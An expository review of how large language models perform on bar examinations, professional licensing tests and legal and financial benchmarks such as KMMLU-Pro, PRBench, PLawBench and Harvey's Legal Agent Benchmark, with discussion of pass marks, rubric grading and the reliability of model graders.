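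A fairer way to compare written answers is to mix the models' work with that of human candidates and mark it all blind. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* did this with answers by eight models and 42 people to three Thai bar questions. The models averaged 13.1 out of 30 and the people 12.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, one point below the best person. Five of the eight models scored at or below the human median of 11.5, well short of the usual pass mark of 15. Blind marking removes one of the main doubts about GPT-4's essays, but three questions are too few to rank the models reliably.

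### Why a pass mark for people may not fit a model

A candidate can pass the bar examination despite getting about a third of the multiple-choice questions wrong. Examiners can accept this because of what they know about people, much of which doesn't apply to models.

Comparing a model with human candidates by total score assumes that its strengths are spread across subjects much as theirs are. GPT-4 got 88% of the contracts questions right but only 65% of those on torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Students' averages in the seven subjects were all between 59% and 72%. Chance explains some of the difference, since each subject has only about 29 questions, and an individual student's scores would also vary more than the averages do. But on about 15% of the torts questions, GPT-4 ranked the correct answer last of the four. The Uniform Bar Examination generally sets no minimum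 for any part, so good results in contracts can offset poor ones in torts.

People also take the examination without books, and Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect takes it with books open, because its parameters store so much of its training text. The comparison is imperfect, since a model can't look up a rule it has misremembered, but it suggests that the same mistake can mean different things for a person and a model. A candidate who forgets a rule may know where to find it and correct the mistake at work, while a model that misapplies a rule it has already seen in many textbooks may not benefit from seeing it again.

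Time limits have a similar effect. Candidates have six hours for 200 questions, or 1 minute 48 seconds each, and some of their errors come from haste and fatigue. They would avoid many of these with more time. A model doesn't get tired, and a reasoning model may already have worked through the question at length. In most professions, new practitioners also continue to learn under supervision, so the pass mark only has to identify people who are ready for that stage.

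A pass mark applies only to the questions and scoring rules it was set for. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) criticises an earlier dataset for splitting Japanese bar questions into separate true-or-false statements. In the examination itself, a candidate often has to judge several statements together, so accuracy on single statements can't be compared with the official pass mark. A pass on the multiple-choice questions also doesn't imply a pass on the essays. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), legal experts gave essays by older models, including o3 and GPT-4o, an average of 25.6 out of 100 and rated about 86% of the essays poor.

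### Korean licences under their own rules

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, applied official passing rules to models as closely as they could. Their test, KMMLU-Pro, contains 2,822 multiple-choice questions from the latest examinations for 14 Korean professional licences in law, accounting, valuation and medicine. Models answered zero-shot with chain of thought. For 12 of the licences, a candidate needs at least 40% in every subject and an average of at least 60%. Candidates for the judicial scrivener licence, which covers preparing legal documents, need only at least 40% in each subject. The bar examination has no fixed pass mark, so the paper used an estimate of 54.22%.

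The table shows some of the results. The last three columns give accuracy in per cent on three of the examinations.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Licences passed | Lawyer | Public accountant | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.1 | 10 | 49.3 | 75.5 | 96.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 77.7 | 12 | 56.0 | 78.9 | 92.7 |
| o3 | 73.6 | 9 | 41.3 | 73.6 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.0 | 10 | 50.0 | 66.8 | 94.7 |
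| DeepSeek R1 | 71.3 | 7 | 38.0 | 66.8 | 92.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.1 | 4 | 41.3 | 61.1 | 90.7 |

No model passed the examinations for public accountants or judicial scriveners. All six models in the table averaged more than 60% on the accountancy examination, so each must have scored below 40% in at least one subject. Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B and o3-mini all scored above 85% on the pharmacists' examination and would have passed comfortably on total score alone, but they failed because of their scores in pharmacy law.

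The number of licences a model passes gives information that accuracy does not. Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B with reasoning and Grok 3 were within 0.3 points of each other in accuracy, but passed four, six and seven licences respectively. Some of this difference may be luck. A model that would get 45% of a subject's questions right in the long run has a one-in-four chance of scoring below 40% on a set of 20.

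Passing in KMMLU-Pro is also easier than obtaining a licence. Hong and colleagues left out the written stages that some professions require. They also left out questions with images that they could not describe in text, which matters in fields such as dentistry. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may pass more of the 14 exams. The minimum score for each subject would still be useful, because a model can have a high average and be weak in one subject.

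### When the pass mark is an estimate

The Korean bar examination passes a certain proportion of candidates, ranked by score, so the pass mark changes from year to year. Hong and colleagues took 900 out of 1,660 points, or 54.22%, as the usual cut-off. A model needs 82 correct answers on the 150 multiple-choice questions in KMMLU-Pro to reach it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 84 with reasoning and 80 without, so it passed only with reasoning. The standard error of such a score is about 4 percentage points, or six questions.

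The estimate may be wrong for these questions because the 1,660 points cover the whole examination, including written papers that KMMLU-Pro omits. If successful candidates do better on multiple choice than on the written papers, the equivalent mark for multiple choice is higher. GPT-4.1 and both versions of Claude would have reached a pass mark of 50%, but no model would have reached 60%.

Chen and colleagues also lacked an exact pass mark for *TW-LegalBench*, because Taiwan publishes only combined admission scores, which include subjects such as English and essay writing. Averaging those scores suggests that candidates need roughly 70–80% on the legal multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81.0% and would pass anywhere in that range, but GPT-5 scored 76.7%, so whether it passes depends on where in the range the pass mark falls.

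Taiwan's essay examinations for lawyers, judges and prosecutors show how much a pass mark can depend on the number of places. All candidates answer the same questions, though the subject weights differ. Lawyers have to be in the top third and reach a minimum score. The threshold for judges and prosecutors depends on how many the state wants to recruit, so answers that fail could pass if it doubled recruitment. Only about 5–10% of those who reach the essay stage clear this threshold. Five of the 13 models met the estimated standard for lawyers, and none met the one for judges and prosecutors.

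The models did not take a Chinese composition paper, so Chen and colleagues also had to estimate what the human candidates would have scored without it. Official examiners marked the people's essays, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the models'. Chen and colleagues therefore caution against using the results to decide whether models could outperform law graduates if human examiners did the marking. The ranking is also puzzling, because Qwen3-235B had the highest total although the judges rated GPT-5 fully correct on 166 points of the marking scheme and Qwen3-235B on only 115. An evaluator who has to estimate a pass mark could report results for a range of plausible marks, so that readers can see which passes depend on the estimate.

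## Written answers and complete professional tasks

Lawyers, analysts and farm advisers rarely receive a problem with four options attached. The neighbour who lost the field would probably write to a lawyer, "He promised to hold the field for me until Friday, then sold it on Wednesday. I accepted on Thursday. Can I make him sell it to me?" The multiple-choice item tests only the legal rule, but the lawyer also has to see that the case depends on whether the promise was binding. She should ask whether the client paid anything for it, because even a small payment could change the answer. She has to weigh a doubtful threat of legal action against the client's interest in continuing to rent the other field, then write a letter the client can use.

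### Grading with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading a written answer. The grader checks one requirement at a time, whereas the model judges in *LEXam* compared each whole answer with a professor's. For *LEXRUBRIC*, a test of Chinese legal questions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) told their experts to put only one requirement in each criterion and to write it so that the grader can answer yes or no. Citing a statute and applying it to the facts are therefore separate criteria. Weights range from −10 to 10, with negative weights for errors.

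This invented rubric is for the neighbour's question, with the marks for one possible answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that she probably has no contract | 9 | Yes | 9 |
| Explains that the promise did not bind the owner because she gave nothing for it | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Asks whether she paid or did anything in return for the promise | 6 | No | 0 |
| Warns that a threat to sue could sour relations with her landlord | 4 | No | 0 |
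| Suggests an alternative, such as a first refusal on the field she rents | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| States that an offer to sell land lapses after two days | −5 | Yes | −5 |

The score is the sum of the points divided by the highest possible total:

(9 + 8 + 3 − 5) / (9 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 3) = 15/30 = 50%.

The answer reaches the right conclusion for the right main reason, so the model would probably have got the multiple-choice item right. The answer lost marks because it left out a question and a risk that it should have included, and contained a made-up rule.

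The score depends on judgements about both weights and criteria. If asking about payment were worth 10 points instead of 6, the same answer would score 44%. Another lawyer might think a firm letter worth the risk, because the owner may pay to avoid a dispute, but this rubric has no points for that advice, however well argued.

### PRBench: questions from lawyers and financial professionals

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics of this kind for 500 legal and 600 financial tasks. It comes from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The 182 professionals who wrote the tasks and rubrics had a law degree or, for finance, a master's degree, a CFA charter or at least six years of experience. They based the questions on their own work or on what clients ask them, and avoided exam-style questions. In about 30% of the tasks, the user adds facts over several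 messages. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, and independent experts judged 93.9% of the criteria valid.

The best of 20 models scored 0.51 out of 1 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of the tasks, the best scores were 0.39 and 0.37, with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro in the lead. Lower scores were inevitable because this half consists of the tasks on which the same 20 models had done worst. The models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

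The models were better at following instructions and giving practical help than at getting the law or the figures right. They often reached a correct conclusion without showing enough reasoning for someone else to check it. Models with similar total scores could differ greatly on particular topics. On criteria about international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16.

On the harder legal tasks, web search raised o3's score from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26. According to Akyürek and colleagues, models that did worse with search tended to rely on their sources instead of giving a coherent answer.

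### PLawBench: clients who leave things out

In *PLAWBENCH*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models deal with confused or incomplete accounts from clients. Thirty-nine legal experts, who had all passed China's national legal examination, wrote 850 tasks with about 12,500 criteria. They adapted court judgments, consultation records and cases from law firms, and spent an average of three hours on each task.

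In the 60 consultation tasks, the client's story is vague or emotional and leaves out facts that decide the case. A client may say that someone "defrauded" him when the events do not amount to fraud. The model earns points by asking about the missing facts. The other tasks are 750 case analyses and 40 legal documents to draft. The table shows the percentage of points that some of the 24 models earned.

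| Model | Consultation | Case analysis | Drafting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 47.9 | 41.7 | 17.9 | 35.8 |

GPT-5.2's first place is doubtful. Its reported drafting score is 68.6, but this should be the average of its scores for plaintiffs' and defendants' documents, as it is for the other models. Those scores are 58.3 and 63.4, which average 60.8. If 60.8 is correct, GPT-5.2's overall score falls to 67.3, just below GPT-5's.

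In the case analyses, GPT-5.2 earned 88% of the points for identifying the facts, 70% for the conclusion, 60% for the reasoning and 49% for the statutes. The best model on statutes, Claude Opus 4.5, earned only 54% of those points. Models often left out the central provision, and several cited repealed law.

In the drafting tasks, some models drew up a lawsuit because the client had asked for one, although the client had no right to sue or had chosen the wrong court. Shi and colleagues call this "blind compliance". A competent lawyer would point out the problem before drafting anything. Multiple-choice items cannot show whether a model would do so, because they contain no bad instructions for it to carry out.

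### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark: every criterion or no credit

The Legal Agent Benchmark comes from Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. It tests models as agents that can open files, run programs and write documents over many steps. In one task, a client is buying a company, and the model has to find each of the company's contracts that the other party could cancel or renegotiate once the company changes hands. The rubric for this task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues, according to Clawdbytes (2026), a summary of Harvey's announcement.

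The model completes a task only if it meets every criterion. Harvey argues that a report that identifies eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price or come to light after the purchase.

On 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* table, which covers 120 unpublished tasks. It completed 27.08% of the tasks but met 96.30% of the criteria. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each graded all the work, and the score is the average of their results.

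Simple arithmetic explains how both figures can be true. If a task has 50 criteria and a model has an independent 97% chance of meeting each one, its chance of completing the task is

0.97⁵⁰ = 0.22.

A model with a 99% chance of meeting each criterion would complete 61% of such tasks. To complete 90%, it would need a 99.8% chance per criterion. A model can therefore score low even when its work is almost complete, and a small improvement in the work can raise the score a great deal.

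At 96.3% per criterion, the formula gives 15% for tasks with 50 criteria, well below Gemini's 27%. Some tasks may have fewer than 50 criteria. Gemini's mistakes may also have been concentrated in certain tasks, leaving more tasks with none.

Under all-or-nothing grading, a single criterion that no answer can meet also makes the whole task impossible to complete. Harvey has removed 17 such criteria from the unpublished tasks. If each belonged to a different task, 14% of the 120 tasks were impossible before the change. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported the first results in May 2026, with a best score of 7.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The faulty criteria are one reason to be cautious about measuring progress from those results.

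A document can meet every criterion and still contain invented facts. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also uses 120 private tasks from Harvey, but gives no credit for work with a serious hallucination, defined as a false statement that would mislead a reader on an important point. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% but averaged 0.06 and scored 15.0%. Astra ranked second here, behind a version of Astra for legal work that scored 20.8%, but 12th in Vals AI's ranking. The two evaluators also used different judges, so the hallucination check may not explain the whole difference.

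### Legal research with and without search tools

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer research questions about US law. Fifteen practising attorneys, averaging 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed 413 questions, each taking about four hours of work. The models can search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion (nine on average) and its citations are genuine.

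In one question, a haulage company stops paying the leasing firm for two refrigerated trailers after the compressors fail and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The company has no right to stop, because in this kind of lease the customer must keep paying once it has accepted the goods. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine sources but missed one of the 12 criteria, Kimi K2.6 met all 12 but cited nothing, and Grok 4.3 never searched the court decisions and earned 76% of the points. All three failed, while five others passed.

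On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* table with 55.77%. Three models followed with 55.29%, a difference of one question on the 208-question test set. The standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, so these scores don't reliably rank the four models.

Most of the details come from the earlier experiment by Drozdov and colleagues, in which 13 models answered all 413 questions and Claude Opus 4.8 led with 42.9%. Pass rates averaged 41.8% for questions with up to six criteria and 15.2% for those with at least 13. This is expected because more criteria give an answer more ways to fail. But many failures were serious, and about 41% involved a criterion with the highest weight, usually the central legal conclusion. Models also did worse on questions where statutes or court decisions conflict, with a pass rate of 20.4%, compared with 29.9% on the rest.

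The models also answered the questions in a single reply without any tools. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and no other model exceeded 7.3%. Claude still earned 63% of the weighted points, so it could supply much of an answer from memory but rarely all of it. Part of the drop may come from the citations, since a model without search tools cannot check web addresses.

### The work of financial analysts

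Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* is a similar test based on the work of financial analysts. In June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.86%, including partial credit. When only perfect answers counted, every model scored below 46%. Models could find simple figures but often failed at multi-step work that required exact numbers and knowledge of industry conventions. By the end of August, the best score with partial credit was 60.60%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a software vendor's guide.

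Examination questions usually specify the period and definitions to use, while an analyst often has to choose them. Someone who asks for a company's profit margin may get 12% from one analyst, who used operating profit, and 9% from another, who used net profit. Both figures can be correct, but the reader has to know how each analyst calculated theirs. *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses how models derive their answers to 928 expert-written tasks, including their choice of source, period, accounting definition and assumptions. The researchers work at OpenAI and Rogo, which sells AI software to financial firms.

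In agriculture, the closest equivalent is the agronomists' ratings of advice for farmers in Kenya and Bihar, but these ratings covered single answers rather than complete tasks.

### Do short questions identify the best models for longer work?

Most of the LegalBench tasks that Guha and colleagues assembled require a short answer, often yes or no. Vals AI has tested many of the same models on both LegalBench and Legal Research Bench. The table shows some of their scores as percentages.

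| Model | LegalBench | Legal Research Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4 | 20.7 |
| Hy4 Preview | 83.8 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | 83.8 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.6 | 43.8 |

Hy4 Preview and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview have the same LegalBench score, but one passes 13 times as many research questions as the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks fifth on LegalBench and 67th on Legal Research Bench.

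Vals AI doesn't publish a correlation between these tables, but readers can calculate one. For the 58 models listed under the same name in both, the rank correlation is 0.60, so in about seven out of ten pairs the model with the higher LegalBench score also does better at research. Among the 20 of them with the highest LegalBench scores, the correlation is only about 0.36. So LegalBench can help a law firm exclude weak models, but it is a poor guide to choosing among strong ones. The reasoning settings may differ between the tables, which could lower both correlations.

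Tests of longer work also rank models somewhat differently from one another. The rank correlation between Harvey's tasks and Legal Research Bench is 0.66 across the 35 models tested on both. The correlation between Harvey's tasks and LegalBench is 0.81, but they share only 11 models, too few for a reliable estimate. Much of this agreement could come from differences in the models' general ability.

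The way a model works may explain some of the disagreement. In the experiment by Drozdov and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used its tools less than any other model and cited 4.0 sources per answer, compared with 8.6 for Claude Opus 4.8. More searching is not always better, though, since Kimi K2.6 used its tools 112 times per question but passed only 15.5% of the questions.

### How reliable are the graders?

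Experts often disagree when they mark written legal work. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading such answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and the average of all 17 professors' marks had a reliability of 0.96. In a German mock examination, 15 or 16 people marked each script, and the highest and lowest marks differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. In another German study, a points scheme reduced the gap from 5.25 to 2.94 points.

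On single criteria, model graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. On PRBench, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.60 between o4-mini and two experts, and was 0.59 between the experts themselves. For Legal Research Bench, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4% of 341 criteria, while pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4%. But Nagl points out that this comparison is uneven. A majority's judgments are less erratic than any one attorney's, so they are easier to agree with.

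When an answer must meet every criterion to pass, a low error rate on single criteria can produce a high error rate on whole answers. GPT-5.4 rejected about 10% of the criteria that the attorneys considered met. If these errors were independent, a perfect answer would have only a 37% chance of passing a rubric with nine criteria. But in 86.7% of cases, GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on whether the whole answer passed, which suggests that the errors were concentrated in a few answers. This evidence is weak because there were only 45 answers.

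A grader can also apply a rubric correctly and still misjudge the work. Nagl cites a Polish study in which a model graded three model-written judgments using the examination committee's criteria and solution, and gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. When a grader adds up points, many small merits can outweigh an error that makes the work useless.

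In another experiment, practising attorneys graded answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they used a rubric. They evidently noticed differences that the rubric's criteria missed. These differences were artificial, though, and a pairwise comparison doesn't show what is wrong with an answer or whether the better one is good enough. Nagl still prefers rubrics because others can check the standard and how the grader applied it.

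The biggest gap in the evidence concerns questions with several defensible answers. Nagl found no study that checked whether an automatic grader of legal answers gives proper credit for a sound solution that differs from the expected one. A model that gave good reasons for advising the neighbour to send a firm letter might therefore lose marks for showing the professional judgement that written questions are supposed to measure.

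### Long answers and tests written by vendors

If a rubric has no negative criteria, each additional paragraph may meet another criterion, and irrelevant paragraphs lose no points. On Legal Research Bench, the attorneys' reference answers average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Across the 13 models, answer length and pass rate had a rank correlation of about 0.7.

Drozdov and colleagues think this reflects ability, because GPT-5.5 came second with only about 990 words. PRBench, which deducts points for errors and irrelevant material, gives their view some support, because its three wordiest models wrote nearly twice as much as the highest-scoring ones. A direct test would be to add true but irrelevant paragraphs to existing answers and grade them again. Nagl recommends this kind of check before anyone relies on a model grader.

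Many of these tests come from companies with an interest in the results. Low scores for general-purpose models help Harvey argue for specialised software, and Grupen and colleagues conclude that law firms will need several models, which Harvey offers. Almost half of the PLawBench team works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, although the best Qwen model came only sixth.

Bias can also enter through the way developers revise a rubric. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, looked for faults in their criteria whenever a smaller Qwen model clearly outscored a larger one. They dropped tasks that still did not separate strong answers from weak ones. This approach assumes that the larger model gives better legal answers, which a benchmark should test.

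Independent evaluators such as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis reduce the risk that a vendor misreports scores, but Harvey still decides what counts as good legal work. Lawyers with no connection to Harvey could read a sample of the documents without seeing the rubric and decide which ones they would send to a client. If they accepted many documents that had failed the rubric, its criteria would be too strict.

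### Models compared with lawyers and analysts

The tables for Harvey's tasks and Legal Research Bench list only models, so it is unclear how lawyers would do under the same rules. A lawyer with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of nine criteria would pass all nine 63% of the time, not far above the leading models' pass rates.

Vals AI did compare AI products with lawyers in an earlier study. Legal Tech Monitor (2025) reports that both specialised legal tools and a general-purpose model matched or exceeded the lawyers' accuracy on research questions. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the study used 200 questions about US law and tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, but none of the market leaders. The study is direct evidence that AI can match lawyers at answering a question someone has already stated clearly, but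 it did not test interviewing a client or deciding what to research.

AllMind cites a test of complete financial reports, Deep FinResearch Bench, in which professional analysts still outscored AI systems, 2.84 to 2.31 on a four-point quality scale. The legal study found the opposite, but task length may not explain the difference, because the field and the grading also differed.

A firm may also want to know how much a model helps the people who use it. Nagl cites an experiment in which help from GPT-4 raised law students' multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essays. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model might help with essays too, but an employer who had looked only at the multiple-choice results would have wrongly expected the students' written work to improve.
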